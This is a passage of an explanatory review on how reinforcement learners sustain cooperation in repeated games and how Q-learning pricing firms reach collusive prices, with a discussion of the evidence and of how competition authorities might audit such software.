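Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, so that mutual cooperation gives each agent 2 per round. Under the grim rule, cooperating forever is worth 2/(1 − γ), while defecting yields 3 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is therefore worth more if γ is above 1/3, or, in general, above c/b.

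Under win-stay, lose-shift, an agent that defects gets 3. Both agents then defect for one round and get 0, after which they cooperate again. The first agent's discounted total over these two rounds is 3 instead of 2 + 2γ, so defecting leaves it worse off if γ is above 1/2. The general condition is γ > c/(b − c). It is stricter than the grim condition because the punishment lasts only one round.

The grim rule works badly once agents explore, because a single accidental defection leads both to defect until they accidentally cooperate in the same round. At ε = 0.1, each agent departs from its preferred action in 5% of rounds, so the wait is 400 rounds on average. A patient agent would do better to cooperate throughout this phase, since it would then wait only about 20 rounds for its partner to cooperate by accident. At γ = 0.99, returning to mutual cooperation is worth about 28.6 to the agent.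 A 5% chance of returning in the next round is worth 0.99 × 0.05 × 28.6 ≈ 1.4, which exceeds the payoff of 1 the agent gives up by cooperating. Cooperating after mutual defection then has the higher value, so the agent no longer follows the grim rule.

The exact formulas of Geng and colleagues give these ranges of γ for b = 3 and c = 1.

| ε | Grim is stable | Win-stay, lose-shift is stable |
|---|---|---|
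| Close to 0 | Above 0.33 | Above 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.34 to 0.995 | Above 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 to 0.97 | Above 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.46 to 0.96 | Above 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 0.51 to 0.97 | Never |

Tit-for-tat, the most famous rule for repeated games, fails for a different reason. Against a partner that copies the agent's last move, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 now and raises it by 3 in the next round, regardless of earlier moves. The agent should therefore always cooperate if γ is above 1/3, even after the partner has defected, and always defect if γ is below 1/3. Either way, it stops playing tit-for-tat. Two agents that both learned to always cooperate would not keep doing so either, because defecting would go unpunished.

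In simulations with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.999, learners that initially preferred to defect in every state moved to win-stay, lose-shift. By the end of these runs ε was 0.01, and at that value the grim rule is stable only up to γ = 0.985, which is below the γ used here. Always defecting was still stable, and Geng and colleagues attribute the learners' escape from it to chance variation in the batches of 64 rounds used for learning.

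*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves, without relying on such luck, that a Q-learner playing against itself can converge to the same rule, win-stay, lose-shift. It also reports similar behaviour in learners that replace the table of values with a neural network. But *Learning to Charge More* (2025) points out that the proof requires both players to share one table of values, and those values to start out optimistic. Two independent agents would have separate tables, which could start with quite different values.

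Tit-for-tat does better if agents learn which rule to use instead of which action to take. Geng and colleagues simulated a population that chose among 100 rules, each with its own probabilities of cooperating after the partner cooperated or defected. The population first favoured defection, then tit-for-tat, and then a generous version that cooperates after about a quarter of defections. It kept cycling after that, but cooperation stayed close to 100%.

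### When play changes the environment

In stochastic games, an agent's actions can also affect its future by changing the environment. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how exploration affects actor-critic learners in these games. The critic estimates action values, and the actor stores the strategy separately and gradually shifts it towards actions with higher values. An entropy bonus keeps the strategy mixed, and its weight has the same role as the temperature T.

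If the critic learns much faster than the actor, the log-odds u of choosing the first of two actions in state s follow

du/dt = Q(s, 1) − Q(s, 2) − Tu.

This is the equation for softmax Q-learners with long-run values in place of immediate rewards. Its rest points are softmax responses to those values.

One of their games is a version of Matching Pennies with two states. Agent 1 wins when the coins match in the first state, and agent 2 does in the second. The state changes whenever agent 1 plays heads. Without exploration and with γ = 0, the agents' strategies cycle forever in each state, as they do in the ordinary game. At γ = 0.95 the strategies become chaotic, and changing the starting probabilities by 0.001 eventually leads to very different paths. With exploration at T = 0.1, nearby paths converge for every γ tested. At γ = 0.95, all ten sampled starting points led to the equilibrium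 in which both agents play heads half the time.

Their other game is a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. If either agent defects, both move to a degraded state, where they earn nothing and have a 5% chance of recovery each round. With γ = 0.9, solving the rest-point equation gives the following stable outcomes.

| Temperature | Cooperation at stable rest points |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13%, or nearly 100% |
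| 1.5 | Nearly 100% |
| 3 | 52%, or nearly 100% |
| 5.5 | 51% |

Cooperating protects the environment only if the partner cooperates too. At a temperature of 0.5, an agent whose partner cooperates 13% of the time gains little by cooperating, so it mostly defects as well. More exploration makes the partner cooperate more often, which raises the long-run value of the agent's own cooperation. The defecting outcome disappears at a temperature of about 0.9. Above about 2, a second outcome appears in which the agents choose almost at random, and above about 4.7 it is the only one left. Geng and colleagues conclude that exploration helps cooperation recover when the environment already rewards it, but doesn't itself make cooperation worthwhile.

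Much of this carries over to Q-learners that use softmax selection. Their update uses the highest value in the next state, whereas the critic uses the average value under the current strategy. With that change, the same calculation still gives a single, highly cooperative rest point at temperatures from about 0.8 to 2.8, instead of 0.9 to 2. The stability results are less certain to carry over, because the critic corrects all its values before the strategy changes, while an incremental Q-learner may act on outdated ones.

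### Firms that learn to set prices

The best-known application of Q-learners with memory is to firms that compete on price. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms with identical costs and similar but not identical products. If the firms played only once, the equilibrium price would be about 1.47, while a monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.92. In each round, each firm chooses one of 15 prices, which range from slightly below 1.47 to slightly above 1.92.

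Each firm remembers both prices from the last round, which gives 225 states and 3,375 values per firm. The discount factor is 0.95. Firms explore with an epsilon-greedy rule, choosing at random in round t with probability ε = exp(−βt). In the main experiment β is 0.000004, so this probability falls to 67% after 100,000 rounds and about 2% after a million. A run ends when neither firm's preferred action in any state has changed for 100,000 rounds. Nearly all runs met this condition.

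Calvano and colleagues measure profits on a scale where 0% is the profit in the one-round equilibrium and 100% is the monopoly profit. Profits averaged 85% over 1,000 runs. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, the average ranged from 70% to 90%.

| Setting | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two firms | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| Two firms with 100 possible prices | 70% |
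| Two firms with a discount factor of 0.35 | 16% |

The last figure is close to competition, since the gaps between the available prices could by themselves produce a gain of about 12%.

To see why the prices stayed high, Calvano and colleagues forced one firm to undercut for a single round after learning had finished. The other firm cut its price in response, and both usually returned to the old prices within five to seven rounds. The undercutting firm lost 3–4% of its discounted profits on average, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. The researchers concluded that the firms had learned to collude by punishing price cuts.

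### Punishment or a failure to learn

High prices alone do not prove collusion as economists define it. Researchers call collusion genuine if the threat of punishment sustains it, and spurious if the firms have merely failed to discover that undercutting would be more profitable. Spurious collusion can occur, since Waltman and Kaymak found in 2008 that Q-learning firms restricted output even without memory, which left them unable to punish each other. The false cooperation of epsilon-greedy learners in the donation game works in much the same way.

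*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) shows how much this kind of collusion depends on timing. In its simulations, firms without memory that keep exploring at a constant rate set high prices when they update at the same time, but close to competitive prices when they update at different times. The likely reason, as with that false cooperation, is that firms that switch together test low prices mostly while the rival's price is low too. More exploration also reduces the collusion, although at very high rates average prices rise again simply because the firms often pick high prices at random.

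Calvano and colleagues have two replies to the suggestion that something similar explains their results. Their learners made only slightly more than competitive profits when they had no memory, and profits also fell when the firms cared less about the future. Both results would be expected if punishment matters, but neither comparison isolates the effect of punishment. A firm without memory has only 15 values to learn, so random exploration tests each one thousands of times instead of about 20. Calvano and colleagues note that a lower discount factor also changes how fast the values adjust.

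Their results on exploration are stronger evidence against the idea that the firms charged high prices merely because they hadn't explored enough. Among learners with memory, profits tended to be highest when exploration was extensive and the learning rate low, though too much exploration or too low a learning rate eventually reduced them. If insufficient exploration were the cause, we would expect profits to be highest when the firms explored little.

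The most thorough case against punishment comes from Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of firms in the same market, with prices settling about two-thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. They then stopped the learning and tested the strategies. The original experiment replicated well, in that a forced one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. Other tests fit less comfortably with punishment:

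- When they forced a firm to raise its price, its rival also responded with a price cut in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, as Epivent and Lambin had found earlier.
- In 914 pairs, the firms returned to the same price or cycle of prices from all 225 states, whatever had disturbed them.
- Against a scripted opponent that would cooperate until undercut and then punish forever, 77% of firms undercut within four rounds.
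- When they paired firms from different training runs, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13, where 0 is competition and 1 is monopoly.

Some of this evidence is also consistent with punishment. Win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium with punishment, yet two agents that play it also return to cooperation from every state and react to any mismatch, including one caused by an agent that was more cooperative than its partner. Calvano and colleagues had found that 92% of their runs returned to the long-run prices from every state, and they took this as a sign that the firms had learned to restart cooperation. The failure against new partners isn't decisive either, because firms with 15 prices to choose from can settle on different conventions. A firm that follows its old convention may undercut a new partner without trying to exploit it.

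The profit available from a better strategy is much harder to explain away. For each firm, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best response to its partner's strategy, taking into account how the partner would react in later rounds. Switching to that response would have raised the firm's discounted profits by 17.5% on average. In all but one pair, at least one firm could have gained by switching. The punishment therefore deters a firm from cutting its price once and then returning to its old strategy, but not from switching to a well-planned alternative.

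This conflicts with the 2020 results, in which about half the runs ended in a Nash equilibrium along the prices actually charged, and firms lost on average only 0.2% by not responding optimally. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the earlier check covered only single price changes, after which the firm resumed its learned strategy. But Calvano and colleagues describe their benchmark as the best response to the rival's strategy, so this may not fully explain the conflict. Most of the 2026 pairs also trained differently, for a fixed two million rounds with regular restarts. However, in five pairs that trained until their strategies stopped changing, the average gain was still 10.4%, far above 0.2%, though the sample is small.

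On this evidence, both accounts are probably partly right. The firms learn reactions that make a simple price cut unprofitable, which learners without memory could not do. But in most pairs these reactions aren't an equilibrium, and the firms stop exploring before they find the more profitable plans. Too little exploration helps explain why the high prices last, but it doesn't fully explain how they arise. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso spread the same amount of exploration over more possible prices, the price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.23 with 200.

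### Evidence beyond epsilon-greedy firms

Nearly all these simulations use epsilon-greedy selection. Calvano and colleagues list softmax selection among their robustness checks but report the results only in an online appendix.

The closest recent test is *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), which trains firms with soft actor-critic, a method that rewards entropy as well as profit. Unlike Q-learners, the firms began to raise prices as soon as they were allowed to. In successful runs, they sustained high prices with punishments that made deviating unprofitable. But not every run succeeded, and the method isn't guaranteed to converge in general. The result makes it less likely that learned punishment is specific to epsilon-greedy selection. It doesn't show what softmax Q-learners would do, because soft actor-critic changes both how firms choose prices and how they learn.

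For the repeated donation game, Geng and colleagues prove that actor-critic learners with softmax strategies and no entropy bonus have the same stable rules as epsilon-greedy Q-learners that rarely explore. Softmax learners at low temperatures should therefore be able to reach win-stay, lose-shift, but the proof does not establish whether they would, or whether they would find its equivalent among 15 prices.

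### What this says about real pricing software

Automated pricing is common. Calvano and colleagues cite a 2015 sample of more than 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon, in which over a third of sellers had automated their prices. But pricing software doesn't necessarily learn, or use Q-learning if it does. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that Q-learning is important or widespread in actual pricing.

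One obstacle is that Q-learning is slow. With settings in the middle of the range Calvano and colleagues tested, firms needed about 850,000 rounds to settle. If firms changed prices every five minutes, this would take about eight years, and for much of that time their prices would be random and often costly. Prices start to rise well before the end, but *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) still considers Q-learning too slow to learn in a live market.

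A firm could train its software in a simulation first. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) calls such exploration a "costless pre-game", because the firm loses no money on bad prices while the software learns. But the software then competes against rivals it didn't train with. When Calvano and colleagues rematched trained firms and let them keep learning, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time, though that still meant tens of thousands of rounds at real prices. A change of rivals, such as a new competitor entering the market, would therefore disrupt this kind of collusion but not necessarily end it.

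Firms can also get the same behaviour without learning. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, the Q-learner learned a rule that rewards cooperation and punishes a deviation for one round. A programmer could write such a rule in a few lines. For rules like this, the conditions for stable cooperation are more informative than the simulated training times, because they show when a rival would profit from cooperating.

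Field studies, including one of German petrol stations, find that pricing algorithms affect competition. They don't establish that the algorithms learned as the simulated firms did, and *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* treats this as an open question. High prices harm customers whether or not punishment sustains them, but what sustains them matters to a competition authority that wants to stop them. Calvano and colleagues propose that authorities obtain suspect software and test it in a simulated market. The 2026 audit suggests that such a test should include forced price increases, unfamiliar rivals and a search for the most profitable deviation, because quite different strategies can look alike after a single forced price cut.
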